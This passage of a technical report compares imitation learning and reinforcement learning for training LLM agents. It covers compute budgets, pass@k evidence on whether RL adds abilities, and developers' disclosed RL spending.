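Most of the compute for imitation in this study went to the teacher. Training the student on a token takes about four times as much compute as running it, by the paper's formula. The student has 8 billion parameters, so training it takes 8 × 4 = 32 units per token. Generating that token with the 70-billion-parameter teacher takes another 70. Imitation therefore uses about 102 units per token and RL about 32, before counting the teacher's failed attempts.

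Suppose a developer has 11 exaFLOPs for training a MiniWoB++ agent. They can use it all on imitation, or switch to RL after 2.5 exaFLOPs, one of the switch points the team examined closely. This example assumes that the run that switched at 2.5 exaFLOPs is the one that matched imitation's best score at 6 exaFLOPs.

| Exaflops spent on | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Generating demonstrations with the teacher | 7.5 | 1.7 |
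| Training the student to imitate them | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| RL | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total to reach the same score | 11 | 6 |

The second plan leaves 5 exaFLOPs, which the developer can use for more RL. That could bring the agent closer to the 63.3% that the combined method reached on unseen tasks, whereas imitation had levelled off at about 57%.

The saving comes entirely from needing fewer demonstrations. Excluding the teacher's compute, imitation takes 3.5 exaFLOPs and the combination takes 4.3. (If the switch came at 4 exaFLOPs instead, the combination would take about 3.3.) A developer who can download suitable demonstrations for free would save little or no compute by switching early, but would still need RL to get past 57%. The paper's formula also adds the teacher's compute for every pass over the demonstrations. If the team reused stored demonstrations, imitation took less than 11 exaFLOPs.

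### Why a single run can mislead

The result of a run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model, and on the random seed, which fixes the chance events in training. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* warns that results from a single seed are noisy and misleading. Changing one setting can also require changing others, so a method may look bad only because it was run with settings that suited a different method.

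Repeating every promising run several times would have taken too much compute. The team instead trained 1,370 configurations, choosing ten settings at random for each, and used a statistical method called bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples of the finished runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once in a sample, and recorded the settings of the best run in each. They then counted how often each value appeared in these best runs. If a value appears only when one particular run is in the sample, its success is probably due to luck.

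The best RL settings depended on how much imitation came first. Choosing training tasks of medium difficulty helped when RL started from the original student but hurt after imitation. The discount rate for later rewards worked best above 0.9 with little or no imitation and at about 0.5 with a lot of it. A developer who tunes RL for one starting point and reuses those settings for the others could therefore misjudge how to divide the budget.

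The low discount factor of 0.5 also makes these settings suited to short tasks. A reward four steps away counts for 6% of its value, which the agent can still learn from. At the first step of a 50-step task, the final reward would count for less than a trillionth of its value.

The saving from 11 to 6 exaFLOPs is approximate. The team used the same hyperparameters (training settings) for every run in that comparison and averaged the best two of ten RL runs. They chose the best two to keep the comparison fair, since the imitation run was also in the top 10% of its kind. But two runs are too few to distinguish a 45% saving from, say, a 30% one.

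### Web and game tasks without an imitation stage

RL alone did much better in some of the environments in *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained Qwen2.5 models without adding an imitation stage, although the models had already learned to follow instructions. The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Staged RL" increases the number of turns the agent may take as training goes on.

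| Environment | Before RL | RL | Staged RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (copies of real kinds of website) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Deep search (questions that need a search engine) | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (a crafting game in text) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments in text) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

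The paper's text gives 16% for ordinary RL on WebArena, but its scores for the individual websites add up to 22%. The paper seems to use only about 50 WebArena tasks, so the further gain from staged RL is two tasks.

The largest gains were in simulated worlds with fixed rules, where actions have clear, repeatable effects. Gains on website and search tasks were smaller. Xi and colleagues attribute this to noisy information and more complicated pages, which make it harder to find a good strategy by trial and error.

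The model scored zero on SciWorld's chemistry-mixing tasks both before and after RL. The paper's text says that every model failed these tasks, but its table reports a 40% success rate for OpenAI's o3, so they were not impossible. Results also depended on the RL algorithm. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 13.5% to 25.8% on deep search with GRPO but ended at 13.3% with REINFORCE++.

An agent with a low starting score can evidently still learn by RL alone. The SciWorld agent started at 1.5% and gained 49 points, while the Llama student started at 8.3% on WorkArena and gained nothing. The same average score can come from a few tasks that an agent always solves, which teach it little more, or from many tasks that it occasionally solves, which give RL successes to reinforce. The studies also used different models and training settings, so the environments may not fully explain the different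 results.

Xi and colleagues also argue that further training is a better use of compute than a larger model. Their 7-billion-parameter agent, trained with staged RL in the five environments, scored about 62% on average, compared with 43% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not trained in them. Training on a task can therefore make up for a tenfold difference in size on that task. Xi and colleagues leave performance in new environments to future work. They also report no agent trained by imitation first, so we can't tell from their results whether a few demonstrations would have reduced the amount of RL needed.

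### Allowing more turns as training progresses

Xi and colleagues introduced staged RL because the number of turns allowed had a large effect on training. In deep search, an agent with a limit of 10 turns improved quickly at first, but its performance then collapsed. An agent with a limit of 5 turns trained steadily but levelled off. In their method, called ScalingInter-RL, the limit h starts low and rises after a fixed number of updates:

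h_next = h + δ

Here δ is the number of turns added. A developer might allow 5 turns at first, then 8, then 10. In deep search, this schedule avoided the collapse and reached a higher reward than either fixed limit.

The likely reason is that an unskilled agent fills a long episode with useless actions, which then receive misplaced credit. A tight limit on episode length leaves less room for such actions, and longer episodes become useful once the agent is skilled enough to use the extra steps. The low limit also reduces the compute needed early in training.

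This differs from training on shorter tasks before longer ones, because the tasks stay the same. An agent limited to 5 calls can't answer a tramway question that takes 50, so in the first stage it would learn only from questions it could answer within that limit. If the training set contained no such questions, the first stage would teach it nothing. The method therefore needs a mixture of short and long tasks, or rewards for partial progress.

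The comparison of turn limits also needs repeated runs, because training may collapse with one seed and not another. Xi and colleagues report their scores without error margins. Staged RL did better than ordinary RL in all five environments, so luck is a less likely explanation for the overall advantage, but several of the differences are only a few points.

### Two experiments on mathematics

Two other studies control the amount of training more precisely, but they use mathematics problems that the model answers in a single reply, so they can't show how errors build up over many turns.

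In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how much pretraining a model needs before RL works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RL to copies saved along the way. For the copy pretrained on 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as well as imitation followed by RL when the model had one attempt per problem.

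The early result, at 4 billion tokens, depends on the random seed. Some runs barely improved, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. Training rewards looked almost the same in a good run and a bad one, so a developer who watched only those rewards would not have noticed the failure.

The amount of RL was also large compared with the pretraining. The listed settings are 10 passes over about 80,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or roughly 26 million attempts. If an attempt averaged 200 tokens, the model generated about 5 billion tokens during RL, more than it had been pretrained on before RL began. The experiment shows that RL can start very early, but not that a small amount of it is enough. In a separate test, 5 attempts per problem led to about the same final accuracy as 64 and used less compute, so some of the 32 attempts per problem were probably unnecessary.

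RL alone did not catch up with imitation followed by RL on MATH, a set of competition problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased that gain substantially. If RL isn't working, a developer may therefore do better to spend more on relevant pretraining data than on a larger model.

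Imitation with one worked solution per problem did worse than RL on GSM8K. With an average of 23 solutions per problem, it roughly matched RL, and adding RL afterwards gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. RL left scores on tests unrelated to mathematics almost unchanged, but imitation lowered them by 4 to 8 points, a loss that a budget based only on compute leaves out.

The other study tests how much RL is worth doing after good imitation. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, then applied GRPO for either 50 or 500 steps. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests. The compute for the 500-step run is an estimate from the paper's formula, assuming that answers were as long as in the 50-step run.

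| Training | Imitation (10¹⁹ operations) | RL (10¹⁹ operations) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.4 | 0 | 52.2 |
| Imitation, then 50 RL steps | 2.4 | 1.2 | 55.6 |
| Imitation, then 500 RL steps | 2.4 | 12 | 57.0 |

The short run gained 3.4 points, while the long run gained 4.8 with about four times as much total compute. The short run's learning rate was five times higher, so stopping the long run after 50 steps, a tenth of the way through, might have produced a smaller gain than the short run did.

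These figures leave out the compute DeepSeek-R1 used to write the solutions, which *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* would have counted. As with OpenResearcher, they also leave out the teacher's own RL, which may partly explain why the student needed so little.

The paper was mainly meant to correct earlier comparisons, in which several teams had reported that mixing imitation and RL in one stage worked better than doing one after the other. Limozin and colleagues found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the imitation baselines. The more serious one made the optimizer discard most examples in each batch without an error message. Fixing both raised the imitation score by 5.7 points on one set of tests. Imitation followed by RL then beat the best published mixed method by 3.8 points on mathematics. The web-agent team used different training software, so the more serious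 bug should not have affected its imitation results.

Mixing imitation and RL may still have some use. Bansal and colleagues averaged an imitation update and an RL update at every step, which improved pass@32 but lowered single-attempt accuracy. This would often be a poor tradeoff for an agent that works alone, because it usually needs to succeed the first time.

### How the division might change for longer tasks

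The advantage of combining the two methods seems to extend to longer tasks, since RL after imitation also helped in Minecraft and in T1. However, the best point to switch from imitation to RL may be quite different for longer tasks. None of these four studies held the budget fixed while varying task length.

The MiniWoB++ scores can be used to show roughly why length matters. Suppose a longer task consists of ten randomly drawn MiniWoB++ tasks in a row, taking up to 50 steps, and the agent has to complete all of them. If the results are independent, the chance of success is the single-task score raised to the tenth power.

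| Agent | One task | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| After imitation | 55.2% | 1 in 380 |
| After imitation and RL | 67.2% | 1 in 53 |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 1 in 98 |

RL from the untrained student would almost never produce a success. This favours putting more of the budget into imitation before the switch, or first applying RL to the short tasks separately. But successful demonstrations also take much more computation to produce, because the teacher needs about 98 attempts for each success on the long task, compared with 1.6 on a short one, and each complete attempt is ten times as long. The developer could join ten successful short demonstrations together, but this would not teach the student to handle tasks in which an early choice affects a later step.

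Longer tasks also give the student more chances to reach situations absent from the demonstrations, which favours more RL. These effects oppose each other, so the best division for a 5-step task is a poor guide to the best one for a 300-step task. To measure the difference, a team could build versions of the same tasks with 5, 50 and 300 steps, give each the same training budget, and vary when RL begins. Each combination would need several seeds, which would take a lot of compute at 300 steps.

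## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

An agent that scores higher after RL may have expanded its abilities, learning to solve tasks it could never solve before. Or it may just solve more reliably the tasks it already solved occasionally, which means RL only elicited abilities the base model had. This affects how much RL an agent needs. If RL only elicits abilities, a small amount may be enough and the agent is limited to what the base model can already do, so a developer who wants a better agent should improve pretraining. If RL can also expand abilities, more of it may continue to improve the agent.

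A rise in success rate from 30% to 60% after reinforcement learning could come from solving tasks the base model couldn't, from solving others more reliably, or from both. To distinguish these, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each task and track how the gap in tasks solved at least once changes as the number of attempts grows.

### What pass@k shows

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

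1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this over all tasks, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. After RL, it has a 60% chance on six of them and never answers the other four correctly.

| Attempts per question | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

RL more than tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt. But when each model gets nine or more attempts per question, the base model answers more of the questions, because the trained model can no longer answer four that the base model sometimes could.

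Researchers can't observe p directly. They make n attempts at each task, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. A task with two successes in 64 attempts has an estimated pass@8 of 24%.

### The base model catches up in mathematics and code

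In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems that the model answers in a single reply. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128.

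The table follows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it trained on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

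The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems. The next 300 added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and lowered pass@256 on new problems by more than 4 points. By then the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times, so the later results measure the effect of more RL on the same data.

A model can reach a correct answer by luck if it gets enough attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19 at least once, all of which the base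 model had also solved.

Their explanation is that RL can reinforce only the answers a model produces, and pretraining determines which answers those are. Text that departs far from what the model learned in pretraining is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Training a model to imitate a stronger one avoids this limit, and in their comparison a student trained this way scored higher than its base model at every k.

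### Replies, including longer training

Several later results agree with Yue and colleagues. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that at the numbers of attempts tested, RL-trained models failed on more previously solvable questions than they newly solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts each, with an average success rate of 23.5%, so RL made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

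Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would change the result. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, reported that it did expand what models could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for RL that presents training problems in a planned order. But longer training does not always help. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy became hard to improve after several hundred steps, possibly because the base model explored too little.

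Some of the contrary evidence is based on too few attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead as k increased, but k went only up to 16. Many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found occurred at larger values of k.

All of these test reasoning without an environment to act in. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL over many turns might work differently, since an agent can get new information by acting and learn from it.

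### Adding a limit on interaction

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to agents that search for information. It introduces PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may interact with the environment at most T times. When T = 0, this is the same as pass@k.

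The second limit matters because some tasks need a chain of actions. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to look up the film, read the director's name, and search for that name. An agent limited to one search can't complete this chain, however many attempts it gets.

The experiment compared three agents built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions:

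- The base agent received only a prompt explaining the search tool.
- The imitation agent learned from 200 demonstrations, one for each training question.
- The RL agent trained on the same 200 questions with GRPO and an outcome reward, for about 16,000 episodes.

Each agent then made 64 attempts at 100 mathematics problems without tools, 100 comparison questions and 100 bridge questions. A comparison question needs two facts that the agent can look up in either order. In a bridge question, like the one about the director, the result of the first search determines what the agent searches for next. The table shows the percentage of questions solved with up to five searches per attempt.

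| Questions and agent | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, base | 18.6 | 43.4 | 69.0 | 82 |
| Comparison, imitation | 39.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85 |
| Comparison, RL | 27.8 | 60.3 | 79.8 | 86 |
| Bridge, base | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
| Bridge, imitation | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73 |
| Bridge, RL | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the RL agent started slightly behind the base agent, then overtook it and widened its lead as the number of attempts, k, grew. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On comparison questions, the RL agent's lead peaked at around four attempts and then shrank to 4 points. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, both agents solved 84 problems at k = 64.

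Zhai and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that RL expanded the agent's abilities on tasks that require chained searches. The RL agent gained five bridge questions that the base agent never solved and lost one that the base agent had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Their resampling gives overlapping ranges of 2 to 8 questions gained and 1 to 5 lost. The imitation agent gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although it had trained on no mathematics, which suggests that a change of this size can arise easily. The RL agent's score on bridge questions also rose from 78 to 81 during the last 150 of its 1,000 training steps, so most of its lead depends on when training stopped.

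The RL agent differs more clearly from the imitation agent. It could solve nine bridge questions that the imitation agent could not, while the imitation agent could solve one that the RL agent could not. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to how the agents learned, since both saw the same questions. But the imitation agent saw one templated demonstration per question, while the RL agent made 80 attempts at each. The RL agent also trained for 55 hours on one GPU, compared with 12 minutes for the imitation agent. Bansal and colleagues found that imitation did worse than RL when trained on one solution per problem but matched it when trained on many.

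The table is less favourable to RL when agents get only one attempt. The base agent was the most accurate on bridge questions, and the imitation agent was the most accurate on comparison questions. The RL agent's lead over the base agent on comparison questions depended on the search limit. With two searches allowed, the base agent scored 31.6% and the RL agent 29.9%, but the base agent did much worse with five.

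The study used one model, one tool and one training run per method, and each question came with only ten paragraphs to search. Both the base and RL agents gained little from more than two searches, so the tasks are very short compared with the tramway question, with its 50 tool calls.

### How known actions can reach new information

Zhai and colleagues also found that the RL agent's search queries were fairly typical of the base model, while its written reasoning about the results was less typical. On the five newly solved questions, the base agent usually found the page containing the connecting name but then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The RL agent copied the right name into its next search.

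RL therefore seems to have taught the agent to combine steps it could already take. If the base agent almost never passes on the right name, it almost never sees the second page or anything that page would have led to. The effect should be larger in longer chains, for the same reason that small differences in per-step reliability became very large over 300 steps.

Zhu and colleagues applied RL to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on five longer tasks: moving across a frozen lake on a grid, programming with feedback from tests, calling software tools, querying databases and working in a terminal. The RL agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts per task (k) increased to as many as 128. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, had found the base model catching up on programming problems answered in one reply, though the two studies used different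 models and test problems.

On terminal tasks, the base model assigned only slightly lower probability to the RL agent's individual actions than to its own. Small differences accumulate over a whole attempt, however, and the RL model assigned successful attempts about 10⁹⁹ times the probability that the base model did. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in ability, because it compares the chances of producing one attempt word for word, including its reasoning, when a huge number of other attempts would also solve the task.

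The RL agents' advantage also depended on having enough turns. The table gives the smaller model's pass@8 at the full turn limit and at a quarter of it.

| Task (full limit) | Base, quarter | RL, quarter | Base, full | RL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake (70 turns) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Tool calling (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
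| Databases (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The short turn limit did not make the programming and database tasks impossible, because an agent can in principle solve each of them in a single turn. RL had mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns, rather than to choose better actions in general. When both models faced the same situation in the programming task, the RL model's action was better only 47% of the time, but this rose to 67% after a deliberately introduced error.

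Part of this weakness comes from how developers train agents. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during RL and told the agent how many turns it had left, scores at a quarter of the full limit rose by about 7.5 points on average, and scores at the full limit did not fall.

### When an ability counts as present

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition makes the boundary nearly impossible to expand. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its limits. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts.

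Every real test stops after some finite number of attempts, k, and the choice of k affects whether RL appears to have added an ability. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Some of the five bridge questions that the RL agent gained may be problems that the base model can also solve, but only rarely.

Suppose the base model completes a long task once in a million attempts. Its pass@k is 0.1% at k = 1,024 and 63% at k = 1,000,000, so whether the ability looks absent or present depends on k. At 50 minutes per attempt, a million attempts would take 95 years of agent time, and someone would still have to identify the successful ones, so the agent would be useless to anyone who needs the task done.

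The answer also depends on whether one tests the whole task or its parts. Suppose a task has three difficult parts, and the base model completes each one 1% of the time. At k = 256, pass@k is 92% for each part but 0.03% for the whole task. If RL raises the success rate on each part to 90%, the agent completes the whole task 73% of the time. The same training run would seem to have made existing abilities reliable if one tested the parts, but to have created a new ability if one tested the whole task.

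A developer deciding how much RL to use can base a less arbitrary threshold on the number of episodes in the budget. If the base model completes a task once in a million attempts, a run of 50,000 episodes, about the size of T1's, would have only a 5% chance of producing at least one success. The same run would produce about 500 successes on a part of the task that the model completes 1% of the time.

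In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an agent's capability as the set of situations from which it can reliably finish the task. Their method expands this set backward along successful recorded attempts, then lets the agent explore situations that the recordings don't contain. To have a good chance of finishing, the agent only needs to reach the edge of the set, even if the goal is still far away. On this account, the base model determines where RL can begin, but the range of what RL can teach grows as the agent improves.

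## How much compute large developers spend on reinforcement learning

T1's run of about 50,000 episodes probably used well under 1% as much compute as pretraining. Large developers have disclosed much larger shares since 2025, ranging from under 4% of pretraining compute to several times the pretraining total, though few of the figures measure the same thing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published an RL share for their leading models.

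### What developers have disclosed

| Model | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | More than 10 times as much RL compute as o1 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL "at pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More compute in post-training than in pretraining the base model |
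| Cursor's Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% of compute in "additional training and RL" |

The first two figures come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which cites the developers.

DeepSeek (2025) argues in its V3.2 report that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little compute after pretraining. Its own budget of more than 10% of pretraining cost covers all post-training, not just RL. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used them to generate training data for the final model. It then trained the final model with RL for thousands more steps. DeepSeek also generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training on agent tasks. It does not say how it divided the budget between these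 stages.

R1-Zero's percentage implies that pretraining its base model took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. If V3.2's pretraining took about as many, its post-training took at least 270,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per hour, the rental price DeepSeek uses elsewhere in the report, 270,000 GPU-hours would cost about $540,000.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has disclosed the highest post-training compute relative to pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the compute used in post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Cursor had scaled RL 20-fold from Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. The post does not name that model or give its size. Small models take little compute to pretrain, so post-training could exceed pretraining without using a large amount of compute.

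Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for three generations of the agent, which makes it possible to see what the 20-fold increase achieved:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 (20 times more RL) | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (base model for Composer 2) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
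| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Twenty times more RL added 6 to 9 points. For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on code and then applied RL. The two stages together added 9 to 25 points to K2.5's scores. The Composer 2 report does not give the compute for either, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from RL. CursorBench also favours Cursor's models, because Cursor trained them in the harness that the test uses.

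Composer 2.5 also starts from K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is Moonshot AI's original training, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot AI. However, Cursor's share includes further pretraining on code, and Moonshot AI's share may include RL. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, 7.6 points higher than Composer 2.

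xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes an RL run on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before and training that was six times as efficient. It gives no absolute figure. At the launch, co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much RL compute as any rival model, as R&D World reported. Elon Musk said that total training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. These claims are hard to reconcile. If xAI had kept Grok 3's pretraining and added an equal amount of RL, total compute would only have doubled. Either pretraining also grew several-fold or Musk's second tenfold increase referred to RL alone.

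### What remains undisclosed

Outsiders do not know how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent on RL for their leading models, how that compares with pretraining compute, how many episodes they ran, or how many training tasks they used and of what types. OpenAI published a chart of o1's performance against RL compute but removed the numbers from the compute axis. Outsiders therefore cannot work out either model's RL compute from the statement that o3 used more than ten times as much RL as o1.

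In October 2025, Ord guessed in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL compute at these three companies had not quite matched pretraining compute but was probably close. He based this on indirect evidence and on what people in the field widely believed. The companies have published nothing since that confirms or refutes his guess.

### Equal operations, unequal bills

RL spending given as a percentage of pretraining can be measured in arithmetic operations, chip time or money. The percentage depends on the measure because chips do less useful arithmetic per second during RL than during pretraining. Most of the work in RL is generating attempts, which a model has to do one token at a time, whereas in pretraining it can process all the tokens of a text at once.

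Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated training costs for Epoch AI with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves. They assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, but their appendix gives 1–10% for RL, so the RL figure is quite uncertain.

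Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and another 10²⁴ for RL. It rents H800 chips at $2 per hour, and each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Stage | Utilisation | GPU-hours | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 25% | 1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| RL, within the main range | 10% | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| RL, within the appendix's range | 3% | 9.4 million | $18.7 million |

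Relative to pretraining, RL's share is 100% by operations but 250% or about 830% by cost. If DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training cost 10% as much as pretraining and consisted entirely of RL at 10% utilisation, it used only 4% as many operations as pretraining.

The count of GPU operations also leaves out the computers that run the tasks. Cursor gives each coding environment its own virtual machine, and its system can manage hundreds of thousands of them in one cluster. These machines add to the cost of training, as did the CPUs that ran Minecraft for VPT.

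Developers usually report compute only for the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If RL takes more trial and error than pretraining, its share of final-run compute understates its share of the developer's total. T1's developers needed several large runs before one worked well, and the study by Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours in total, four times as many as its largest run.

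### Ord's comparison with inference

A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model think for longer. OpenAI's o1 chart plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against both RL compute and inference compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord worked out from the spacing that each covers a factor of about 100. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute.

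The RL line is roughly half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute (10²) would take 10,000 times more RL compute (10⁴). A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which fits the estimate.

The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. If the rise over two tenfold increases is read as 33 points, each increase adds 16.5 points. Gaining 60 points would then take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300, which is less than half of 10,000.

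Ord's rule implies that ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as three times more thinking per answer. He thinks this was a good trade at first. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's used 10%, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase might be feasible, but that scaling RL further would no longer be possible with little extra compute. He estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute.

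Expensive RL can still be worthwhile if it saves enough on running the model. Let R be what a developer has spent on RL and D what it expects to spend on running the model. Increasing RL tenfold costs an extra 9R, while tripling the length of every answer costs an extra 2D, so more RL is cheaper as long as R is less than about 22% of D. A company with many users could therefore have reason to spend more on RL than on pretraining, even if Ord's rule is exactly right.

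### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do, but points out that RL also lets models complete tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible before, including many of METR's. This matters particularly for long-horizon agents, because an agent that loses track of its work after 20 steps gains little from being allowed 300.

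Epoch AI mainly criticizes Ord for estimating the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then. Khatri and colleagues found in one comparison that their own method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller budgets than OpenAI's.

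The cost of long answers may also fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5 to 10 times per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the output of larger ones.

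Cursor's results partly test Ord's forecast, because its agents kept improving after post-training compute exceeded pretraining compute. The results don't refute the forecast, because Cursor also changed its base model, tasks and methods along the way, and a 20-fold increase in RL on the same base model brought fairly modest gains.

### Ceilings on what more compute can achieve

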